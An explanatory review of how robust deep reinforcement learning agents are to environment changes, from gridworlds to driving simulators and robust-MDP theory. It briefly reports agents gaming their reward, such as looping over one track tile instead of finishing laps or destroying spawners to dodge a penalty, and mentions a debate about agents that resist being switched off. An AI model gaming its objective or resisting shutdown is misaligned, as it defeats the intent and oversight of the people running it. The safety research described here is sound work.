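# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents, from simple environments to driving simulators

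## What robustness means for a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a simulated street, and after each action it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. An agent is robust to the extent that it still performs well when the environment differs from the one it trained in. Many agents are not robust. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that agents perform well in familiar, controlled environments but are susceptible to minor variations in conditions. *Deep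 Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents' scores dropped sharply even on simplified versions of the Atari video games they had trained on. The paper attributes the drops to shortcuts, which are cues that predict reward in training but no longer do so when the environment changes.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

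Suppose a simulated car has to drive 200 metres down a street behind another car, stop if the traffic light at the end is red, and then turn right. It makes a decision ten times a second.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the position and speed of both cars, the colour of the light and the grip of the tyres. The *action* is a steering angle and an acceleration. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Choosing to brake at 4 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second slows the car by 0.4 metres per second on dry asphalt, but by less on ice. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, say +1 for completing the turn, −1 for a collision and a very small penalty for harsh braking. A problem with these four parts is called a Markov decision process,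 "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

In practice the car does not measure its tyres' grip directly. The policy receives an *observation*, which may omit part of the state or represent it inaccurately, and the problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process. A policy with some memory of past observations can partly compensate, since the way the car responded when it last braked provides information about the road.

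Training adjusts the agent to maximize its expected *return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards from now on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds away counts about 0.37 times as much as one now (0.99¹⁰⁰). With γ at 0.9, it counts for almost nothing, so training does little to make the car slow down early for the light.

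For a very small problem, the policy could be a table with one row per state. A street has far too many states for a table, so *deep* reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that maps an observation to action probabilities. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. The network also produces an action for observations that did not occur in training, but nothing in the training procedure guarantees that the action is sensible.

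A research system has the same parts, but more of them. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Every tenth of a second, the policy receives the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the positions of the 200 nearest road elements and some information about its own car. It then picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering angles. Each car has up to eight waypoints to reach, and each one it reaches adds 0.25 to its reward. A collision at a speed of v metres per second reduces the reward by C(1 + 0.1v), where C is a weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a car with C at 1 loses 2 points, which is the total reward for eight waypoints, while a car with C near 0 loses almost nothing. The weights of most reward terms vary randomly from car to car, and the policy receives them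 as inputs, so one network can produce both careful and reckless driving. This is called reward conditioning.

### What can change between training and test

An environment perturbation is a change to the environment between training and test. It helps to sort perturbations by the part of the problem they affect.

| What changes | In the driving example | In a game |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A sensor misjudges the distance to the car ahead | The colours on the screen change |
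| Actions | The wheels turn 9 degrees when the policy commands 10 | One joystick press in ten has no effect |
| Dynamics | Rain lengthens the braking distance | Gravity in a jumping game rises by 10% |
| Layout or starting state | A van stands in the lane from the start | An onion lies on a kitchen counter that was always empty in training |
| Other agents | The car ahead brakes for no visible reason | The opponent in *Pong* returns the ball at unfamiliar angles |

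Researchers classify disturbances differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty robotics and control tasks, inserts "disruptors" at three points: between the environment and the agent's observation, between the agent's chosen action and its execution, and in the environment itself. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, groups errors in observations and actions as signal perturbations, separate from changes in gravity, friction and the hands' starting pose. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) similarly separates disturbances to the agent (sensor and actuator noise of 1 to 4%) from disturbances to the environment (stronger gravity and pushes of 5 or 10 newtons). *Robust Gymnasium* and *OmniPiano* also allow for a corrupted reward. Schott and colleagues leave reward out because a policy no longer depends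 on the reward function once training ends.

Errors in observations and changes in dynamics lead to failure in different ways. Schott and colleagues point out that an error in an observation doesn't change the true state and matters only if it changes the agent's decision. If the sensor is off by 20 centimetres but the policy would have braked anyway, the error has no effect. Ice changes the dynamics, so it affects where the car ends up whatever the policy decides, and that difference carries into every later state. Formally, an action error is also a change in dynamics, because a car that turns 9 degrees on a command of 10 is mathematically the same as a car with weaker steering.

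The size of a layout change is hard to measure. Sensor noise can be measured as the distance between the true reading and the false one, but there is no obvious distance between a kitchen with an onion on the counter and a kitchen without. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) count the changes made to a kitchen in the cooking game *Overcooked*. Adding an onion or a dish to an empty counter, or onions to an empty pot, counts as one unit of perturbation. The change happens once, before the first move, and must be one that could arise in ordinary play. This rule is reasonable for a kitchen, but it provides no way to equate one onion with 1% of sensor noise, so a drop in score under one kind of perturbation is hard to compare with a drop under another.

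Other agents could also count as part of the dynamics. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept this in theory but leave multi-agent problems out of their survey because the methods are so different. For driving, a separate category for other agents seems worth keeping because other drivers, unlike a wet road, respond to what the car does.

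### Average case, worst case, and whose robustness

A perturbation usually comes in many strengths, and there are two common ways to summarize an agent's results across them. Average-case robustness is the expected return when the perturbation follows some probability distribution. Worst-case robustness, also called adversarial robustness, is the lowest return over a set of allowed perturbations. In an invented example for the street above, a brisk policy scores 100 on dry asphalt, 90 in the wet and 10 on ice, while a cautious policy scores 75, 70 and 65. If 80% of days are dry, 15% wet and 5% icy, the brisk policy averages 94 and the cautious one about 74, but their worst-case scores are 10 and 65.

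Training can aim at either figure. Training for the worst case is a max–min problem, in which the policy maximises the return that remains after an adversary has picked the most harmful allowed perturbation. Researchers study this problem in the theory of robust Markov decision processes. The adversary is usually an optimisation algorithm, though Gu and colleagues also use a large language model that receives the task, the current state and the reward and outputs the disturbance directly. The result depends heavily on which perturbations are allowed. If the set includes a street with no grip at all, no policy can stop the car there, and the worst case no longer separates good policies from bad ones. Schott and colleagues report that with an extremely large set, training ends in a policy that gives every action the same probability.

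So far, robustness has referred to one finished policy, but a training method can also be reliable or unreliable. A laboratory that trains ten policies and keeps the only good one may well have a robust agent, but its training method is unreliable. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure the reliability of policies and methods separately. For a fixed policy, they measure how much the score varies across repeated runs. For a method, they measure how much the results vary across training runs, which may differ only in the random seed. In both cases they report the spread (the range of the middle half of the results) and the risk, which is the average over some worst fraction of the results and so falls between the plain average and the single worst case. In their tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, the algorithms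 with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

### The robustness gap

Nominal performance is the score an agent gets in the unchanged training environment. The robustness gap is nominal performance minus performance under a stated perturbation. Robustness tests are normally zero-shot, so the agent gets no further training in the changed environment.

The gap can be absolute, in points, or relative, as a share of nominal performance, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A scores 200 on a dry street and 150 on a wet one, while agent B scores 100 and 60. A loses 50 points and B loses 40, so B looks more robust. But A loses 25% of its nominal performance and B loses 40%, so A looks more robust on the relative measure. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing by performance when comparing algorithms, on the grounds that variability tends to grow with the score.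 But a relative gap depends on where the scale has its zero. If every car received 400 extra points for starting, A would go from 600 to 550 and B from 500 to 460. The relative gaps would be 8.3% and 8.0%, so B would look more robust again, even though both cars drove exactly as before.

A small gap also doesn't mean that an agent performs well. Kirk and colleagues discuss the related generalisation gap, the difference between results on training data and on test data, and note that a model which performs at random chance on both has a gap of zero. The test conditions may also be easier than the training conditions, which hides a real weakness. They advise reporting the gap alongside test performance, never in place of it. In driving, people care most about the failures, which can rise sharply even when the gap is small. A policy that completes 99 out of 100 routes on dry roads and 97 in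 the wet has a relative gap of about 2%, but it fails three times as many routes in the wet.

### Driving simulators

A driving simulator is a program that models a road, the vehicles on it and often pedestrians and signals, and updates them in small time steps in response to the driver's actions. This allows closed-loop tests, in which the agent's actions affect what it observes next. Some simulators render the scene as a camera would record it. The best known is CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which is built on a commercial game engine. The 2017 version had two towns, 18 combinations of weather and light, and controls for steering, throttle and brake. CARLA's current documentation lists lidar and radar as well as cameras. Simulating this much detail takes a lot of computation, which limited the 2017 reinforcement learning agent to 10 million steps, about 12 days of driving.

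Other simulators drop the images and represent traffic as a list of objects with positions, speeds and outlines. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes one that starts its scenes from recordings of real traffic. The other cars can repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that keeps a car on its path and at a distance from the car ahead. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for self-play, which is training in which copies of the same policy control the other cars. It runs at 300,000 training steps a second on a single graphics processor, so the 10 million steps of the 2017 experiment would take about half a minute, though each step contains far less. An object-level simulator can test a policy on slippery roads or with rude drivers, but it cannot test how sun glare on a camera affects the policy.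 Experiments in CARLA do not always test vision either. Sisask and colleagues gave their policies there the true positions of the other road users and the detailed map.

### Task complexity and training diversity

Task complexity, or how hard it is to act well in an environment, has several parts that researchers can count. One is the number of dimensions of the state and the action. *Robust Gymnasium* includes maze tasks for a ball that moves in two degrees of freedom and for a four-legged robot with eight. Both have the same aim, but the robot also has to control its legs. Another part is the horizon, the number of decisions in an episode. In *Comfort by Construction* (2026), a study of driving policies in PufferDrive, an episode lasts 9.1 seconds, or 91 decisions, while the Tartu episodes last between 200 and 400 decisions. A third part is hidden information, such as the grip of the tyres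 or a pedestrian behind a van. Waymax users can set this directly by choosing what each agent observes. The last part is the number of other agents. *Pong* has one, each Tartu episode starts with 32 (a few of them parked), and a Waymax scene has up to 128 objects of all kinds. An environment can be complex in one part and simple in another. For example, chess has a long horizon but no hidden information, while a hand of poker has hidden information but a short horizon.

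Training diversity, a separate matter, is the number of different versions of the environment that the agent meets in training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this with a standard model, the contextual Markov decision process, in which each episode begins by drawing a context (a level, a map, a friction value) that stays fixed until the episode ends. Training and testing draw from different sets of contexts. Diversity can be high in simple games and low in driving. The standard procedure in Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range. The CARLA agent of 2017 trained in a single town with 2.9 kilometres of road and four kinds of weather, whereas the policies in *Comfort by Construction* trained on 80,000 recorded scenes and were tested on 10,000 new ones.

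The number of versions is also of little use without knowing how they differ. Eighty thousand street scenes contain no diversity in road grip if every car has the same tyres. Domain randomisation deliberately adds such missing diversity by training on randomly varied versions of the simulator. Sisask and colleagues draw a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 for each car and multiply its steering and acceleration commands by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Levels generated from a random seed offer less control, and Kirk and colleagues argue that environments built purely in this way limit how precise an experiment can be. An Atari agent trained on one unchanging game and a driving policy trained on 80,000 scenes differ in both complexity and diversity, so if the driving policy had a smaller robustness gap, one could not tell which difference had caused it.

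## The argument from simple environments to complex ones

Testing a driving policy takes a detailed simulator and a lot of computation, and when the policy fails, the cause can be hard to find. Small environments need little computation, and a researcher can change one thing in them at a time. It would therefore be useful if results in small environments predicted results in complex ones. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) call their very small environments "minimal safety checks" and argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely in real, safety-critical settings, where testing is much more complicated.

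The argument is about learning algorithms, not finished policies. It holds that if an algorithm produces fragile policies for crossing a small grid, it will probably also produce fragile policies when used to train a driving agent.

### The gridworld tests

A gridworld is a board of cells, at most 10 by 10 in this suite, on which the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. In most of the environments, reaching a goal cell earns 50 points and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 8 steps therefore scores 42, and one that pushes against a wall for the whole episode scores −100.

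The researchers judge the agent by a performance function, which measures how well it does what they want and which the agent never observes. In five of the nine environments, which Leike and colleagues call specification problems, this function differs from the reward. On a small race track, for example, the agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. In the other four, called robustness problems, the two functions are identical, so an agent that behaves badly also loses reward.

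Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that were recent at the time. A2C adjusts its policy using only experience from the current version of that policy. Rainbow estimates the return that each action will lead to, and also learns from stored experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. Three of the robustness problems involve something other than a change between training and test:

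- In *island navigation*, a robot has to reach the goal without touching water, even while it is still learning. Both algorithms found the way, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.
- In *friend or foe*, the agent picks one of two boxes. In one of its three rooms, an opponent predicts the choice from past choices and puts the reward in the other box, so the agent has to be unpredictable. A2C learned to choose at random and did almost as well as possible. Rainbow relied on the random moves that it makes for exploration, and did poorly once training had reduced these to 1% of its moves.
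- In *whisky and gold*, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, after which 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky. A version of Rainbow with a different update rule, called Sarsa, learned to walk around it.

The whisky result shows that small environments can help isolate the cause of an agent's behavior. Rainbow's usual rule estimates the value of the best available actions as if the agent could always carry them out, so a drunk agent still seems to be a few steps from the gold. Sarsa estimates the value of what the agent actually does, including its stumbles. Two agents that differ only in this rule behave differently, so the rule must be the cause. Robustness research still uses gridworlds for this reason. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three algorithms in a 30-by-30 grid because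 researchers can change each component of that environment while keeping the others fixed.

### Lava world

The fourth robustness problem, lava world, does involve an environment perturbation. The agent has to reach the goal without stepping into a lake of lava. Training always uses the same layout, in which the shortest route runs right beside the lava. In the test, the safe crossing is one cell higher or lower, so the lava blocks the previous best route and the agent has to take a slightly longer one (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*).

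The researchers trained each algorithm for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training sometimes collapsed. Rainbow still averaged −72.5 in the test, and A2C averaged −78.5. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) puts the best possible score at roughly 40. If the agents came close to that in training, a shift of one cell caused a robustness gap of more than 110 points.

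Some agents ran straight at the lava, as an agent repeating a memorised route would. Others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode, which a memorised route would not explain. The policy receives the whole grid as a table of numbers, so moving the lava also changes the policy's input. The unfamiliar input alone was probably enough to disrupt these policies, even in cells where the right move had not changed.

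Çağatan and Zhao repeated the tests with large language models, which received the grid as text with no explanation of the goal. Lava world was again the hardest of the four robustness problems. The four models averaged between −54.7 and −6.5 there, but all of them nearly solved both island navigation and whisky and gold. The models had no training on the original layout, so they had no nominal performance from which to measure a robustness gap. The cause of failure was also different. In one episode, GPT-5-mini wrongly reasoned that it was in line with the gap and moved up into the lava.

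The researchers then trained smaller language models on the grids by reinforcement learning. In lava world these models improved steadily, and their validation scores stayed close to their training scores, though this is evidence of robustness only if validation used the shifted lava. In island navigation, which A2C and Rainbow had solved, models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They mistook it for the goal, and they lost fewer points by drowning early than by wandering about. An environment that is trivial for one kind of agent can therefore be too hard for another, so a failure in a simple environment reveals something about the method, though not necessarily much about how it would perform elsewhere.

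### Two inferences and their premises

*AI Safety Gridworlds* argues that algorithms that fail in simple environments are likely to fail in complex ones. It does not claim that success carries over, for example that an algorithm that copes with shifted lava will also cope with shifted traffic lanes. Leike and colleagues write that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove its absence, and that gridworlds leave out every problem that arises from complexity itself.

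| | Failure predicts failure | Success predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The complex setting contains the difficulty that defeated the method | The complex setting adds no difficulty that would defeat the method |
| Resources | Nothing in the complex setting supplies what the method lacked | The complex setting still supplies everything the method relied on |
| Method | Both settings use the same method | Both settings use the same method |

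The agent in lava world fails when the edge between safe and fatal ground is not where it was in training. Driving presents the same difficulty, since roadworks move lanes, but it may also supply what was missing from training in lava world. A driving agent that trains on recorded scenes, as in *Comfort by Construction*, encounters lane edges in many positions. If A2C failed in lava world because it saw only one layout, that cause does not apply to such an agent's handling of lane edges. It could still apply to features that never vary in the recorded scenes, such as road grip.

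The word "method" is also ambiguous. If it means only the learning algorithm, the same method can produce opposite results in the two settings when the training data differ. If it means the whole training procedure, including the data, then the driving agent and the lava agent were trained with different methods, and the argument doesn't apply to them. The argument is most persuasive when the perturbed feature varied by a similar amount in both training procedures.

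Inferring that a method will succeed in a complex environment because it succeeded in a simple one requires ruling out every new difficulty, including those nobody has thought of. Inferring failure requires only that one known difficulty carries over and that nothing makes up for it. A method may also succeed on a grid because of something a larger environment lacks. A 10-by-10 grid has at most 100 positions, so over a million training steps an agent can spend an average of 10,000 steps in each, whereas on a street almost no situation recurs exactly.

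### How much a test result should change an estimate

Since the premises are rarely certain, it helps to treat a simple test as evidence and work out how strong it is. To use made-up numbers, suppose that 30% of the algorithms under consideration would be robust in the complex setting, and that each of these passes the simple test with probability 0.95, while each of the others passes with probability 0.6.

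Out of 1,000 algorithms, 300 are robust in the complex setting, and 285 of them pass the simple test. The other 700 are not robust, and 420 of them pass. So 705 algorithms pass in all, and 285 of these, or about 40%, are robust. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

P(robust | pass) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.40

The remaining 295 algorithms fail, and only 15 of these, about 5%, are robust in the complex setting. A pass therefore raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.40, and a failure lowers it to 0.05.

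Failure is stronger evidence than passing because it is rare among the robust algorithms. They fail 5% of the time and the non-robust algorithms 40%, a ratio of one to eight. Passing is common in both groups, at 95% and 60%, a ratio of only about 1.6 to one. This fits the idea of a minimal check, which should be easy enough that any algorithm worth deploying passes it. A harder test would make passing more informative. If only 10% of the non-robust algorithms passed and nothing else changed, a pass would raise the estimated probability that an algorithm is robust to about 0.80.

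If both groups pass with probability 0.6, then 180 of the 300 robust algorithms pass, along with 420 of the 700 others. Robust algorithms make up 30% of the 600 that pass and 30% of the 400 that fail. The test result therefore doesn't help predict which algorithms are robust in the complex setting, even though it may measure something real about the simple one.

Which of these cases applies depends on how often algorithms that are robust in the complex setting pass the simple test, compared with algorithms that are not. Calling an environment simple, or its difficulty basic, does not settle this. Estimating the two rates properly would require testing many algorithms in both settings.

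### Whether lava world gives the agent a fair chance

The main objection to the failure inference is that a simple environment may offer no experience from which the agent could learn the right behaviour, in which case the failure is not a defect of the method. In lava world, for example, the lava never moves during training. A policy that memorises which cells to avoid therefore earns exactly as much reward as one that looks for lava and avoids it, provided that both take the shortest route. Relying on the lava's position is a shortcut that training does not penalise.

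Training even discourages caution, because a route that stays farther from the lava takes more steps and so earns less reward. The route's advantage appears only in the test, when the agent has stopped learning. Leike and colleagues suggest that agents have an incentive to overcome robustness problems, since a more robust agent would collect more reward. This is true of an agent that keeps learning after the environment changes, but an agent in a zero-shot test cannot learn from the change.

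As a rule of thumb, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter, he expects a trained model to be robust to changes in a feature if, and only if, that feature varied during training. For example, an agent that only ever has to walk to yellow pyramids can specialise in yellow, and it will go to pyramids of other colours only if the colour varied in training. Shah calls the rule a first approximation and not literally true, though experiments with larger numbers of training levels broadly support it. If an agent trains on a single layout, any change to that layout is outside its experience. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a similar obstacle test, notes that freeing one blocked cell is already a major shift for such an agent.

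The objection is that even good algorithms often fail the simple test. Suppose, in the numerical example, that 20% of the robust algorithms pass lava world and 10% of the others do. Of 1,000 algorithms, 870 now fail, and 240 of these are robust in the complex setting. A failure lowers the estimated probability that an algorithm is robust there only from 0.30 to 0.28. A pass is rarer but more informative, since it raises the estimate to 0.46.

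Leike and colleagues chose the single layout deliberately, because with many variants in training the test would no longer require strong generalisation. They say an agent could pass either by reacting to the lava it currently observes or by planning a route that keeps as far from the lava as the training layout allows. The cautious route is a good reply to the objection, because an agent can learn from one layout where the lava is and stay well clear of it. A2C and Rainbow fail to do this because they maximise expected return and give no weight to a margin of safety. This property of the algorithms would carry over to a street. But a margin protects only against the kind of change it is meant for, so distance from the lava does not help an agent if the goal moves.

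Another reply is that no training set contains everything. However many streets a driving agent has seen, it will eventually face a change that never occurred in training, and it will then be in the same position as A2C facing the shifted lava. This logic seems to hold, but how often such changes matter is an empirical question.

A narrower and more defensible inference is that failure in lava world predicts failure in complex environments under changes that training in both left out.

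In a 2022 online discussion, people who work on AI safety disagreed about whether gridworlds are still worth using. They were discussing agents that resist being switched off, but their arguments also apply to lava world. One participant argued that gridworlds capture the essence of a problem but not of its solution, because they have no room for rich human feedback or a rich model of the world. This participant also thought the results were so predictable that describing a gridworld is as informative as running it. Another replied that a good solution must at least scale down to simple environments, and that nobody should trust an algorithm in a large simulation if it fails in a small one. Critics of gridworlds answered that a solution may need something only a rich environment has, such as a detailed way for people to indicate what they want.

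The disagreement is about whether complex settings supply what the simple one lacked. Lava world lacked variation in its layout, which complex settings often have, so the critics have a point. The evidence is also weaker because the failures were predictable. Leike and colleagues call their own results unsurprising, because nobody had designed the two algorithms for these problems. If nearly every standard algorithm fails these tests, however well it would do elsewhere, one more failure barely changes the estimate of how an algorithm will do in a complex setting.

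### Richer test environments

One response is to keep the grid and vary the layout. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates many different instances of an environment descended from lava world. The grids are still small enough to solve with an exact planning method, so a researcher can check whether a task that an agent failed was possible.

SafeLife makes the environment itself more complex. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, object that small hand-made environments encourage "safety by overfitting", in which a method suits the test and nothing else. Their levels are computer-generated 26-by-26 grids that follow Conway's Game of Life, in which cells come alive or die depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns points by creating or removing patterns of living cells, and the benchmark tests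 whether it damages green patterns that have no effect on its reward. SafeLife 1.0 therefore measures side effects, not robustness, although Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* mentions distributional shift as a planned extension. It is still relevant because it shows what can happen to a method when the setting becomes more complex.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple remedy, a penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. On boards where nothing moves unless the agent acts, the penalty reduced the damage, but the agent also did somewhat worse at its main task. The method relied on this stillness, so on more complex boards with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, the penalty also applied to changes the agent had not caused. Agents responded by destroying the spawners.

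A more sophisticated penalty, attainable utility preservation, carried over better. It penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve other, arbitrary goals, compared with doing nothing. It had worked in gridworlds with dozens of states, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied it to SafeLife, which has billions. Side effects fell to 28% of the unpenalised agent's level on an easy building task and 39% on one with spawners, but only to 63% on a building task with more green patterns and about 75% on a removal task. This partly supports the inference from simple environments to complex ones, but the method had changed. In the gridworlds, the other goals were random functions of the observation. Learning those in SafeLife would have taken far too much experience, so the researchers replaced them with a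 single goal derived from a compressed version of the observation. They also scored the agents on the levels used for training.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, come closest to testing the success inference for robustness. They began with 5-by-5 grids, each with one lava cell and one goal, and tested agents on layouts not used in training. After training on 1,000 layouts, agents using DQN, a standard algorithm, still walked into lava on some new ones, so a lack of varied experience cannot fully explain such failures. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced the deaths significantly, as did adding a "blocker", a classifier trained to recognise fatal moves and veto them.

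The researchers then moved to a simplified version of CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. With between 10 and 200 training levels, combining five networks did not significantly reduce deaths. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference. A fatal move on the grid kills the agent one step later, whereas a fatal jump in CoinRun lands it in the lava several steps later, and it cannot change course in the air. A driver who enters a bend too fast is in a similar position.

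The comparison is imperfect because the CoinRun agents used a different learning algorithm, fewer networks and no blocker. With 10 training levels, disagreement among the five networks still helped predict a death one step ahead, which is in principle early enough to call for human help. It helped less in predicting a death ten steps ahead.

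## What theory says about perturbations and problem size

Theorists have proved limits on how much a perturbation can reduce a policy's performance and on how much data it takes to learn a robust policy. Several of these limits depend on the size of the problem. They have not proved that robustness always falls, or always rises, as problems get larger. Such a proof would cover every environment at once and avoid the difficulty Kenton and colleagues had in separating one cause from another.

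### The worst model in a set

In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published what are now standard references on the robust Markov decision process, the max–min problem behind worst-case training. Here the adversary has a set 𝒫 of transition functions to choose from, called the uncertainty set, and the aim is to find the policy π that solves

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ),

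where R(π, P) is the expected return of π when the transition function is P. The set usually contains every transition function within some distance of a nominal one, which represents the training environment.

The difficulty of this problem depends on the shape of the set. A set is *rectangular* if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of the others. Suppose a car crosses two bridges in a crosswind. It loses 10 points on the first bridge if the wind blows from the left, 10 points on the second if it blows from the right, and none otherwise. If the wind keeps the same direction for the whole drive, the worst case is a loss of 10 points. A rectangular set also includes winds that change direction between the bridges, so its worst case is a loss of 20.

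Rectangularity makes the calculation manageable because the adversary's choice splits into many small ones. If the adversary can also choose separately for each action, the best worst-case return V(s) from a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the standard equation for an ordinary Markov decision process with a minimum added. A computer can solve it by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, a method called dynamic programming.

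Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément (2026) proves this in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, using the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. In the proof, the agent makes no choices and earns a point each time it is at its home junction. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the agent away from home. The probabilities of the roads into each junction must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out. The adversary therefore can't choose the probabilities at each junction independently, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular. The rule also limits the average time between visits home to the number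 of junctions. The adversary can push the agent's return down to the lowest value this limit allows only if the complete round trip exists, so computing the worst case would also solve the road problem.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, dynamic programming can handle only rectangular sets. Many realistic perturbations, such as changes in gravity, tyre grip or a steady wind, are not rectangular because they affect every state together. A researcher can enlarge the set until it is rectangular, but the policy must then account for conditions that cannot occur. With ten bridges and a wind from the left or right at each, the enlarged set contains 1,024 wind patterns, only two of which are steady.

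### Perturbed observations

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent still observes the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process to study errors in observations. An adversary replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a set B(s) of allowed errors, such as all positions within the error of a car's GPS receiver. The policy picks an action for ν(s), but the car moves from s, so it may hit a wall that is closer than the false position implies. A partially observable Markov decision process also has faulty observations, but their errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas this adversary picks the most harmful error in every state.

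For a fixed policy, dynamic programming can again find the worst adversary. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that sometimes no policy is best in every state, and that a policy that acts at random can outperform every deterministic one. In an example with three states, the adversary disguises the states so that the normally optimal policy always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that picks actions at random ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot reduce its reward.

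They also prove a limit on the damage. The loss in return from any state is at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R · D,

where R is the largest possible reward for one step, in absolute value, and D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed error can cause. D is a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If no allowed error changes the decision, D is zero and so is the loss.

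The constant grows quickly with the discount factor. With R at 1, it is 182 when γ is 0.9 and 19,802 when γ is 0.99. No policy can lose more than 2/(1−γ) points, which is 20 and 200 for these two values of γ, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.11 and 0.01 respectively.

### The simulation lemma

A similar result covers changes in the dynamics. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the simulation lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. It compares one policy in two environments that have the same states and actions. In the version that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give, rewards lie between 0 and 1. In any state, the expected rewards in the two environments differ by at most ε_R, and the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_T. The policy's expected returns,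 V and V̂, then satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T / (2(1−γ)²)

from every starting state. If V is the return in the training environment and V̂ the return in the test environment, the lemma limits the size of the robustness gap.

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future decisions that matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. For the car that makes ten decisions a second, these are 1 second and 10 seconds. At each step, at most ε_T/2 of the probability goes to the wrong next state, where the agent can lose its entire future return, which is at most 1/(1−γ). The same error can recur at each of the roughly 1/(1−γ) steps that matter, so the second term contains the square of the horizon. An error in the reward affects only the step on which it occurs, so its term contains the horizon only once.

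Suppose a perturbation shifts 1% of the transition probability to different next states at each step, so that ε_T is 0.02, and leaves the rewards unchanged. With γ at 0.9, the lemma limits the gap to 0.9 points out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 99 points out of a possible 100. This bound is 110 times larger, and the lemma no longer rules out the possibility that the same small perturbation destroys almost the entire return.

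This does not mean that it will. The lemma is an upper bound, which rules out larger gaps but does not predict that a gap will be anywhere near that large. It is also looser than it needs to be. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof allows fresh probability to go astray at every step, until more than all of it has done so. They keep track of the share that is still on course and obtain

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)).

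In the example above, this gives a largest possible loss of 0.83 points when γ is 0.9 and about 50 when γ is 0.99, an increase of about sixtyfold. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their paper as showing that the old lemma's dependence on the horizon is "structurally tight", but that is accurate only for very small errors, where the old formula is the best linear approximation to the new one.

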